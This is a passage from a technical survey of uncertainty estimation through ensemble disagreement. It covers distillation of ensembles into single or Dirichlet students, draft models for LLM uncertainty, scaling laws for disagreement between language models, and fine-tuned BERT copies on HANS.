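where D_T and D_S are the average pairwise divergences among the teachers and among the student's members. This looks for images on which the teachers disagree but the student's members agree, which is where the student has most to learn. It measures the teachers' divergence directly, so it doesn't depend on their Jacobians being related. To save time, each step uses one random pair of teachers and the corresponding pair of student members.

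In a test with two teachers on CIFAR-100, this method made the student's members differ more than the earlier method did, on both training and test images. The student also had a better likelihood.

After training, Nam, Lee and colleagues average the members' rank-one factors into the shared weights W:

W_final = W ∘ [(1/M) Σₘ rₘ sₘᵀ]

Averaging the members' weights works only if the members are not in separate minima. To keep them in one region of low error, the method initialises every factor in r and s to 1, instead of using random signs, and penalises departures from 1. In the two-teacher test, the error did not rise between the weights of the two members, as it did with an ordinary BatchEnsemble student.

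With four teachers on CIFAR-100, the averaged network had an accuracy of 80.0% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.792. A BatchEnsemble student that was trained on the same kind of changed images and kept its four members had an accuracy of 79.6% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.818. The averaged network was also faster, taking 0.107 milliseconds per image compared with 0.288 for the BatchEnsemble student.

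The averaged network is a single network and so has no disagreement, yet it had a better likelihood than the student with four members. Nam, Lee and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 0.888 for one ordinary network and 0.768 for two, and interpolating between these values gives the averaged network a deep-ensemble equivalent of about 1.8. A model can therefore have a high equivalent without any disagreement.

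The averaged network also handled corrupted images better than an ordinary student trained on the teachers' average. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy was 51.4%, slightly above the four teachers' 51.1%. Its calibration error was 0.208, compared with 0.341 for the ordinary student and 0.114 for the teachers. Disagreement between the teachers helped train a better single network, but engineers can't measure that disagreement from the single network to use it as a warning.

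### Copying members or predicting their spread

One-to-one distillation needs a separate part of the student for every teacher. Distribution distillation avoids this by training one network to predict the distribution of the teachers' predictions. Nam, Yoon and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, with a single run of each. With four teachers, their one-to-one student, a BatchEnsemble, was 94.0% accurate and the distribution student 92.1%. With 32 teachers, the distribution student still reached only 93.5%. It also did worse on likelihood and calibration. They did not compare disagreement.

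Tran and colleagues did include the distribution student, with 50 teachers, and got a different ranking. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its mutual information was 0.028, compared with 0.0074 for Hydra and 0.1055 for the ensemble, although its accuracy was only 87.3%. On ordinary handwritten digits, however, its mutual information was 0.116 and the ensemble's was about 0.00001, so the student showed disagreement on images where the teachers hardly disagreed.

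## Distilling the spread of an ensemble's predictions

A distribution student has no members to compare, so engineers measure disagreement by the spread it predicts for each input. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales trained such students to detect unfamiliar images nearly as well as an ensemble of 100 networks. But a student can represent only the patterns of disagreement that its mathematical form allows, and it isn't trained to match the ensemble on inputs far from those used in distillation.

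### A distribution over predictions

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each label. The student outputs a positive number α_c for each label c instead, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to every possible prediction π:

density(π) ∝ Π π(c)^(α_c − 1)

Let α₀ be the sum of the numbers. The probability of label c has mean m = α_c/α₀ and variance m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1) across the predictions. The ratios between the numbers therefore determine the average prediction, and if those ratios stay fixed, a larger sum makes the predictions cluster more closely around it.

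With two labels, Dirichlet distributions with parameters (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an average prediction of (0.5, 0.5). For (5, 5), most predictions lie near that average, and each label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.15. For (0.5, 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.35 and the density is highest where one label has almost all the probability, as in an ensemble whose members give high probability to different labels.

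Mutual information has an exact formula, so there is no need to draw samples:

MI = H(α/α₀) + Σ (α_c/α₀) [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions. For (5, 5), the difference in the brackets is −(1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10) = −0.646, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.646, or about 0.05 nats. For (0.5, 0.5), the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.386, or about 0.31 nats.

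### Fitting the student to its teachers

Malinin and colleagues treat each teacher's prediction as a random draw from the student's Dirichlet and train the student to make those draws as likely as possible. For one image and M teachers, the loss is

L = Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c (α_c − 1) ln pₘ(c)

The first two terms keep the total probability at 1, and the last lowers the loss when the student places density where the teachers' predictions lie. The loss doesn't use the correct label, so the student can train on any image that the teachers can process.

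On training images, almost all the teachers' predictions give the correct label a probability close to 1. An untrained student puts most of its density near the prediction that gives every label equal probability, so the two distributions hardly overlap and are hard to bring together in training. Malinin and colleagues therefore start with a temperature of 10, which softens the teachers' predictions and evens out the student's parameters. They later lower it steadily to 1, which restores the teachers' original differences. In their tests, training succeeded only with a starting temperature of at least 5. Using more than 20 teachers brought no clear benefit.

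### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main experiments used VGG-16, an older image network, in ensembles of 100. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar test images from unfamiliar ones. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs. The columns for the single network and the student of the average use entropy, and the other three use mutual information.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Single network | Student of the average | Distribution student | Distribution student, extra images | Ensemble of 100 |
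|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.889 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 0.756 | 0.738 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.817 |
| Tiny ImageNet / LSUN | 0.675 | 0.687 | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| Tiny ImageNet / CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.731 | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

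The extra images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 student and from CIFAR-10 for the other two. The teachers had not trained on these images and presumably disagreed about them more than about their own training images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and LSUN as the unfamiliar data, the distribution student kept 64% of the ensemble's improvement over a single network, and 85% when it was also trained on the extra images.

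Part of this gain comes from the extra images themselves, which raised the score of the student trained on the average from 0.738 to 0.806 in the same test. With the extra images, the distribution student scored 0.836 by entropy and 0.865 by mutual information, so about half of its remaining lead over the other student came from being able to isolate disagreement.

The student's uncertainty was close to the ensemble's on familiar CIFAR-10 images but consistently higher on unfamiliar ones, so it did not match the size of the ensemble's disagreement. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the loss causes this overestimate, because it heavily penalises a student that gives low density to any teacher's prediction, and a wide distribution avoids that penalty. They point out that the overestimate did not harm the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast,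 a distribution student had only about a quarter of its teachers' mutual information on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An engineer can therefore set a threshold on the student's mutual information, but should not assume that the ensemble would give the same value.

### Inputs far from the distillation data

An ensemble computes its disagreement anew for every input, whereas the student learns that disagreement from the distillation data and extrapolates to any other input.

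Malinin and colleagues showed this with 3,000 points arranged in three spiral arms, one for each class. They distilled 100 small networks into one student, using only the training points. The student reproduced the networks' disagreement near the spirals, but its mutual information was low in some areas far from them, where it should have been high. To correct this, they sampled a ring of distant points, recorded the teachers' predictions there and added them to the distillation data.

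Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, took the same precaution in a regression problem. They trained ten networks on a noisy sine curve between −3 and 3, then distilled them on inputs between −5 and 5. The student's uncertainty behaved like the ensemble's over the whole range. So a student can copy disagreement outside the teachers' training data. But this student did not have to extrapolate, because it had seen the teachers' predictions there.

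Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, prove a limit on the error of a related kind of student. If the teachers' distribution and the student's both change smoothly from one input to another, then

error at x ≤ error at the nearest distillation point + C · distance to that point

for some constant C. The actual error may be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens with distance. Park, Lee and colleagues advise choosing distillation data similar to the inputs expected in use. That is hard to do for distribution shift, since an engineer who knew which unfamiliar inputs to expect could have included them in the training data.

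### Two camps of teachers

The Dirichlet also limits what the student can copy on the distillation data itself. Suppose half the teachers give "cow", "camel" and "horse" the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the other half give (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The teachers all agree on the probability of "horse", but they form two groups that disagree on "cow" and "camel".

The Dirichlet that best fits these predictions has parameters of about (2.73, 2.73, 1.04). Its density peaks near (0.49, 0.49, 0.01), a prediction that no teacher made. It also gives the probability of "horse" a standard deviation of 0.13, although every teacher gave "horse" exactly 0.1. A Dirichlet has only one number, α₀, to control the spread of all the labels' probabilities, so it cannot keep one probability fixed while the others vary. Its density also can have only one peak where every label has a nonzero probability.

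The fitted Dirichlet preserves the amount of disagreement much better in this example. Its mutual information is 0.135 nats, compared with 0.147 for the teachers. The match is worse for two teachers that predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The best-fitting Dirichlet then has a peak at each end, but its mutual information is only 0.43 nats, compared with 0.64 for the teachers.

A distribution student can therefore show that the teachers disagree about the cow on the beach, but not that one group relies on the animal's shape and the other on the background. An engineer has to examine the teachers themselves to find that out.

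Lindqvist and colleagues allow other distributions. In their framework, the student predicts the parameters of any distribution v over the teachers' outputs zₘ, and minimises

L = −(1/M) Σ ln v(zₘ)

For classifiers, they use a normal distribution over the raw scores, with a separate variance for each score and no correlation between scores. This avoids the temperature schedule and extends to regression, but a normal distribution also has only one peak. For the two camps, that peak corresponds to a prediction of about (0.44, 0.44, 0.12), which again lies between them.

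They tested this student on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using ten-model ensembles from Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark. The student was about as well calibrated as the ensemble and slightly less accurate. Both scores depend only on the final prediction, so the test does not measure how much disagreement the student kept under distribution shift.

Park, Lee and colleagues also use a normal distribution, but over whole functions. When the output is a single number, their student predicts

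f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x) · Z

where μ(x) is the average prediction, Φ(x) is a list of numbers that the network computes from the input, and Z is a list of random numbers. One draw of Z gives a prediction for every input, so it acts like an artificial ensemble member. An engineer could check whether the same artificial member misjudges both a cow on sand and a camel on grass. A Dirichlet student can't answer that question, because it describes each image separately. Park, Lee and colleagues report better uncertainty estimates than earlier distillation methods, including in tests on distribution shift and on fine-tuned language models.

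### When there are thousands of labels

Distribution distillation with the original loss breaks down on tasks with many labels. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, traced the problem to the loss's gradient. For the student's raw score on label c, it is

α_c [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σ ln pₘ(c)]

The logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the least likely labels produce large gradients. For example, an untrained student might have 1,000 labels with every α_c equal to 1, and its teachers might give the correct label a probability of 0.9999 and split the rest equally. The gradient is then 7.5 in size for the correct label and 8.6 for each of the other 999, or about 8,600 in total. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the correct label's gradient is about as large as all the others combined.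 Most of the Dirichlet student's gradient therefore comes from how the teachers divide the remaining 0.0001 of the probability among labels that hardly matter.

Ryabinin and colleagues replace the teachers' individual predictions with one target Dirichlet for each image, which they call a proxy. Its parameters are

β_c = q(c) · β₀ + 1, with β₀ = (K − 1) / [2 · (1/M) Σ KL(q ‖ pₘ)]

where q is the teachers' average prediction and K is the number of labels. The sum measures how far the teachers are from their consensus, like mutual information but with the two sides of the divergence exchanged. The more they disagree, the smaller β₀ becomes and the wider the proxy spreads. The student then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its own Dirichlet to the proxy. Measured in that direction, the divergence keeps the gradient for the likely labels large, while the opposite direction has the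 same fault as the original loss.

They used this method to distill ensembles for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and for English–German translation, where the network chooses each piece of text from about 40,000 options. They could not get the original loss to begin converging on either task. They report that the students trained with the new method did better than networks trained from scratch and gave uncertainty estimates competitive with the ensembles'.

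The proxy keeps only the average and a single number for the spread, so it loses the teachers' split into two groups before training starts. Ryabinin and colleagues accept this loss because they want the student to rank inputs by disagreement in a similar order to the ensemble.

van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy Performance*, used the proxy loss in a system that keeps track of what a user wants, such as a cheap Italian restaurant. They passed the student's mutual information, entropy and confidence to the program that chooses the system's next action. Dialogues improved with both simulated and human users, though this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mutual information.

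### Networks that learn their uncertainty from labels

A network can also learn to output a Dirichlet without any teachers, which saves the cost of training an ensemble. This approach is known as evidential deep learning. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, examined what such networks learn. For a common group of losses, the best possible network outputs

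α_c = 1 + η(c)/λ

where η(c) is the true probability of label c for that input, and λ is a setting that controls the strength of regularisation. The formula does not contain the number of training examples, so the uncertainty doesn't disappear even with unlimited data.

For an input with two equally likely labels, a λ of 0.1 gives parameters of (6, 6) and mutual information of 0.040 nats, while a λ of 0.01 gives (51, 51) and 0.005 nats. Lowering λ alone therefore cuts the network's apparent epistemic uncertainty by a factor of eight, much as lowering the dropout rate reduces dropout's disagreement. In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the networks' mutual information stayed almost constant as the training set grew, although their accuracy improved. They report that *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also finds a gap between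 what these networks learn and an ideal reference distribution.

Many papers claim state-of-the-art results for evidential networks in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues agree that these networks can be efficient detectors, but they object to reading the output as a measure of missing knowledge.

The detection results can also depend heavily on which extra images are used. Malinin and colleagues also tested a Prior Network, which learns from labels and is trained to output an even Dirichlet on images the engineer has marked as unfamiliar. When trained on CIFAR-10, the Prior Network detected LSUN images better than the ensemble did (0.958 against 0.944). When trained on CIFAR-100, it scored only 0.727 on Tiny ImageNet, while the distribution student with the same extra images scored 0.805. The distribution student doesn't need anyone to mark images as unfamiliar, because it learns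 to match how much the teachers disagree on each image.

Shen and colleagues recommend distillation as the remedy, since teachers that differ in their random starts or training data give the student disagreement to learn from. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, students distilled from an ensemble, or from networks trained on different random subsets of the data, were better than evidential networks at detecting unfamiliar images and their own errors, most clearly on CIFAR-100. Their argument depends on the teachers coming to agree on familiar inputs as data accumulate, while still disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. The graph networks that Vieira and colleagues tested show that an ensemble does not always behave this way.

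### Small draft models for a large language model

Training several large language models just to compare them is usually too expensive. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use draft models instead. These are small language models that some systems already run to propose the next few tokens (pieces of text) for the large target model to check.

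If K drafts make the predictions q₁ to q_K, with average q̄, and p is the average prediction of the large models they stand in for, then

(1/K) Σ KL(q_k ‖ p) = MI among the drafts + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

This identity also splits the loss of a student trained on several teachers. Park, Yeom and colleagues call the first term on the right the variance and the second the bias, and use the sum of the two to estimate the target's epistemic uncertainty. They distil the average of the large models into one network so that they can obtain p in a single pass.

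The identity is exact, but the estimate assumes that the drafts differ as plausible versions of the target would. Suppose every version of the target predicts (0.9, 0.1) and every draft predicts (0.6, 0.4). The versions of the target agree completely, so their mutual information is zero. But the estimate is 0.31 nats, all of it from the bias term, because the drafts are worse models.

Park, Yeom and colleagues also used a substitute for an ensemble of independently trained models. They made three versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by adding random low-rank noise to its weights, and treated the disagreement among these versions as the true value. In the image experiments of Fort and colleagues, perturbing one network's weights produced at most 40% as much disagreement on house numbers as independent training runs did. The drafts may therefore match the noisy copies closely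 and still miss much of what separately trained language models would disagree about.

The drafts had 3 billion weights and learned from the 8-billion-weight model's answers to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table compares their estimates with the noisy copies' disagreement. The root-mean-square error measures how far apart the two sets of values are, and the rank correlation measures how similarly the two sets order the cases.

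| Draft models | Root-mean-square error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.3266 | 0.8781 |
| Same data, different noise in the starting weights | 0.3166 | 0.9159 |
| Different data and different noise | 0.3140 | 0.9175 |
| Different data only | 0.2036 | 0.9165 |

Training the drafts on different data reduced the error by about 38% compared with undistilled drafts, but it did not improve the ranking compared with the other two distilled versions.

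Park, Yeom and colleagues credit the different data, and argue that drafts trained on the same data collapse towards the target's average. Their other results suggest that noise in the starting weights causes the error, because drafts with both different data and noisy starting weights had almost as large an error as drafts with noise alone. One trained draft, run three times with fresh noise in its weights, had an error of 0.2122, nearly as low as that of six separate drafts, so disagreement between separately trained drafts contributed little.

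The estimates were also no better at finding wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with distilled drafts, 0.785 with undistilled drafts, and 0.782 with TokUR, which runs the large model several times with perturbed weights. Distillation did lower the calibration error, from 0.076 to 0.058.

The 3-billion-weight drafts also don't clearly save computation. Running six of them plus one pass of the 8-billion-weight model uses 26 billion weights per token, compared with 24 billion for three passes of the large model. Using 1-billion-weight drafts reduces the total to 14 billion, with an AUROC of 0.778. The method adds little computation only when a system already runs all six drafts to speed up its answers.

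Park, Yeom and colleagues used GSM8K for both distillation and evaluation, so they did not test the method under distribution shift. On a legal or medical question, the drafts would have to extrapolate, as the student did far from the spirals. A suitable test would use subjects absent from the distillation data and check whether the drafts' uncertainty estimate rises on questions where several separately trained large models contradict each other.

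## Language models that share their pretraining

Developers rarely train the same large language model twice. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token over a large collection of text, takes most of the compute, and a deep ensemble of five would take five times as much. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training for a particular task, takes little enough compute to repeat, so the members of a language-model ensemble are usually fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. These copies can still give contradictory answers to questions that the fine-tuning data don't settle. But experiments with small language models suggest that sharing pretraining removes most of the disagreement that separately pretrained models would have.

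### One large model or several smaller ones

A developer with enough compute to train two models could instead train one larger model, which usually predicts text better. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared single models with ensembles of two or three smaller ones that had the same total number of weights or used the same training compute. Most of the ensembles did worse, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew.

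The fitted curves imply that a pair of models will outperform one model of twice the size if the models are large enough. For Pythia, a family of open research models, each member of the pair would need between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights, if all the models trained on the same text. On specialised text such as chess games and molecular formulas, many ensembles already did better than the single model.

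### What the copies share

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's weights, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 trainable numbers, 0.4% as many as W. A LoRA ensemble stores one copy of W and a separate A and B for each member.

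B normally starts at zero, so every member begins with exactly the pretrained model's predictions. The members then diverge only because each has different random starting values in A and is trained on the examples in a different order. The networks in a deep ensemble start with only their design in common.

Pretraining still affects how a model processes text after fine-tuning. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how much attention models give to each token of a document. Agreement was 0.97 between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, and 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size that differed only in their pretraining seed. The seed comparison used longer texts, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and models with similar attention may still make different predictions.

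### Disagreement shrinks slowly with size

To measure disagreement between language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the logarithms of the members' probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, then rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. With G for this pooled prediction, the disagreement, which they call the geometric spread, is

ρ = (1/M) Σ KL(G ‖ pₘ)

The disagreement measure is zero when all members agree and nearly equals mutual information when their predictions are close. It is multiplied by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of members, so that ensembles with different numbers of members are comparable. It is also divided by the number of bytes of text, because models split text into tokens differently.

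Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly used existing models, including three public families with pretraining runs repeated under different seeds. The runs for one family, Pythia, come from *PolyPythias* (2025), which pretrained small language models fifty times and found their performance largely stable across seeds. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also paired models of similar size from two generations of Qwen, which differ in training data as well as seed. They also trained their own small models that read text one byte at a time. In all, they made 72 comparisons between public models on web text collected in August 2026, which few of the models could have seen in training.

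The disagreement between models with N weights followed a power law, ρ = c · (N/10⁹)^−γ, where c is the disagreement at a billion weights and γ sets how fast the disagreement shrinks as N grows.

| Family | Members at each size | Weights per member | Exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6–10 seeds | 14–405 million | 0.138 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 3 seeds | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 |
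| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 3 seeds | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 |
| Delphi | 3 seeds | 447 million–9.7 billion | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 2 generations | 0.5–14.8 billion | 0.118 |
| Byte-level models | 2–3 seeds | 0.9–170 million | 0.082 |

For Delphi, c is 0.0249 nats per byte. A tenfold increase in size multiplies the disagreement by 10^−0.2 = 0.63, so the law gives 0.0157 at 10 billion weights. For the largest Delphi models, which have 9.7 billion weights, the law gives 0.0158, and the measured disagreement was 0.0162. Halving the disagreement requires models 2^(1/0.2) = 32 times as large, or about 150 times as large with Pythia's exponent.

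The law describes whole families of models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The largest Delphi models also trained on about 130 times as much text as the smallest. This difference seems to matter little, because disagreement among the byte-level models hardly changed with more training once they had read about 25 bytes per weight.

Kirsch also found that disagreement falls as image networks widen, but the decline here is slow enough that even large models still disagree measurably. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a fixed model was about them, disagreement fell quickly with model size on easy tokens but persisted on hard ones.

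Disagreement also increased under distribution shift. It was higher on chess games, molecular formulas, folk tunes in text notation and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher. Disagreement on these texts still followed an approximate power law in model size.

### The error that disagreement cannot show

Disagreement can shrink because the models know more, or because they all make the same mistakes. To separate these, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a model's prediction error. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Part of this loss, E, is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. The rest divides exactly:

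average member's loss − E = (average member's loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − E)

The first bracket equals the geometric spread, before the correction for the number of members. It is the error that pooling removes, and they call it visible because it appears as disagreement between the members. The second bracket is the error that remains after pooling, which they call invisible because comparing the members cannot reveal it.

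Suppose the true probabilities of two possible next words are (0.9, 0.1), and two models predict (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). Their average error is 0.29 nats, of which 0.09 is visible as disagreement between the models and 0.20 is invisible. If both models predicted (0.6, 0.4) instead, the error would be 0.23 nats, all of it invisible because the models agree.

The table shows the split for Delphi, with E set to 0.334 nats per byte. This is the lowest loss of any model tested, so the true E should be no higher.

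| Weights per member | Average member's loss | Error above 0.334 | Disagreement | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.665 | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 0.520 | 0.186 | 0.021 | 11.1% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Disagreement fell by about half, but the error fell by two-thirds, so the visible share rose. The rise depends on the value of E, which is unknown. If text were fully predictable and E were zero, the visible share for Delphi would fall with model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values between 0.260 and 0.334 plausible, and within that range the share rises in every family. Extrapolating to a trillion weights gives a visible share between 11% and 25% for Delphi.

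Disagreement therefore reveals only a small part of the members' error, even in a deep ensemble of language models with separate pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute most of the rest to limited capacity, meaning that no model of that size could make the right prediction. The rest also includes errors from training all members on the same flawed data, as with the skin-lesion classifiers that would all rely on surgeons' ink marks.

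Even when disagreement reveals only a small share of the error, it can help identify the passages where the error is larger. At the largest size in each public family, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in estimated error between passages, while a single model's entropy explained 10% to 27%. This suggests that disagreement provides information beyond a member's own uncertainty. However, the true probabilities are unknown, so the error is estimated as the divergence from a stronger model. By the equation above, this estimate includes disagreement as one of its terms, which raises the correlation. For the byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

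### How much shared training removes

Pretrained copies can also separate before pretraining ends. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a byte-level model for part of its run, made a copy, and let the original and the copy finish on the same remaining text in different orders. They compared this pair with two models that had different starting weights and different data orders from the beginning. If b/T is the share of training that the pair had in common, the share of disagreement lost was about

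0.857 · (b/T)^0.445

| Shared part of training | Disagreement lost, from the law | Disagreement lost, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |

The measured ranges cover five model sizes on a second sample of text. Sharing the early part of training removes the most disagreement for its length, with the first eighth removing about a third. Zamparo, Brunet and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Functional Diversity throughout Neural Network Training*, found the same pattern in networks that trained on different data orders. The networks' diversity fell rapidly at the start, and longer training did not restore it.

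Sharing half of the training saves a quarter of the compute for a pair but loses about 63% of the disagreement. The law does not extend to ordinary fine-tuning, which begins after all of pretraining (b/T = 1). At that point the formula gives a loss of 86%, but the two models are still identical, so the true loss is 100%. The models had at most 170 million weights, and each size had only one parent model and one independent pair.

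Training LoRA adapters instead of all the weights reduced the disagreement further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze models that had completed 62.5% of their training and trained two adapters on each, using the remaining text. The adapter pairs kept 9% to 18% of the disagreement between independently trained models, compared with 25% to 38% for pairs that continued training all their weights from the same point.

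| Weights in the model | All weights trained | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, highest rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 25% | 11% | 9% |
| 50 million | 32% | 10% | 14% |
| 170 million | 38% | 10% | 18% |

A higher rank always improved the individual members, but it increased disagreement only in the larger models. The low-rank restriction may not be the only cause of the loss, because the adapters also used a different optimiser, with a learning rate chosen on a small model.

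*LoRA-Ensemble* (2026), by Mühlematter and colleagues, reports good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who use independently pretrained models as their standard, point out that the paper compares LoRA ensembles with ensembles whose members were also fine-tuned from a shared model. The members of a LoRA ensemble can disagree as much as fully fine-tuned copies of one model, yet much less than separately pretrained models.

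Rewarding disagreement did not solve the problem. In one experiment, adding a bonus to the copy's loss for differing from the original raised disagreement to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former level, but the members' predictions worsened enough to cancel almost all of the gain from pooling. The extra disagreement came mainly from new errors by the copy, as can happen with strong penalties on agreement between heads.

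### A hundred copies of BERT

An older experiment shows that fine-tuning alone can produce large differences. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of their new output layer and the order in which they saw the examples.

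On new MNLI sentence pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. In MNLI, a sentence often follows from another that contains all its words, so a model can learn to judge by shared words rather than by who did what to whom. That shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

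| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Noun taken from a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence turned into a false active one | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the swapped sentences, the best and worst copies must have contradicted each other at least 66% of the time. This is a clear case of underspecification, because the training data did not determine whether word order mattered. But all 100 copies failed on nearly every passive sentence, so disagreement within an ensemble would not have revealed those errors.

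*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same 100 copies. The copies that handled word overlap well and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate regions of low error, with higher error between them. So fine-tuning from one starting point can lead to separate minima with different behaviour.

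The amount of variation depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task, and separates real differences from the chance effects of a small test set. The real standard deviation in error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose fine-tuning is less stable. The chance effects of a small test set can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

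The BERT result is compatible with the disagreement lost through late branching. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues continued the same prediction task and averaged disagreement over ordinary text, while McCoy and colleagues trained on a new task and examined sentences for which the training data allowed two rules. An average over ordinary MNLI pairs would have hidden the differences between the copies. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the copies would have differed even more if BERT's pretraining had also been repeated for each one.

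### Random heads and the prediction of accuracy

McCoy and colleagues changed the output layer and the data order together, so their experiment does not show which one mattered. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) separates their effects by testing whether disagreement grows enough under distribution shift.

When models lose accuracy on shifted data, the accuracy on shifted data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on familiar data. In many collections of networks trained from scratch, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line. With Φ⁻¹ for a transformation that stretches percentages near 0% and 100%,

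Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can find a and b from agreement and use them to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. This works only if the models disagree more as they become less accurate. If two models agreed on 90% of familiar inputs and 88% of shifted ones, the method would predict almost no loss of accuracy, even if the accuracy of both had dropped from 90% to 60% because they made the same mistakes.

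The study fine-tuned many copies of a single pretrained model and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights of the output head, the order of the data, or a random 10% subset of the data. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy as a percentage of the true value. The two SQuAD columns, which test question answering, give the error in the estimated F1 score instead, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

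| What differed between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | SQuAD to Amazon reviews | SQuAD to Reddit posts | MNLI to SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Random heads gave the best estimates in every test. With the other two sources of randomness, the copies agreed too much on shifted data, so the method overestimated their accuracy. The source of randomness did not matter in this way for networks trained from scratch for many epochs.

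The image result seems to conflict with the collapse of linear heads on a frozen backbone, because these copies were also linear heads on frozen features. They probably still disagreed because training was short and they kept part of their different starting weights. Even if their disagreement happens to grow at the right rate, some of it may come from incomplete training, unlike the disagreement in an ensemble trained to convergence.

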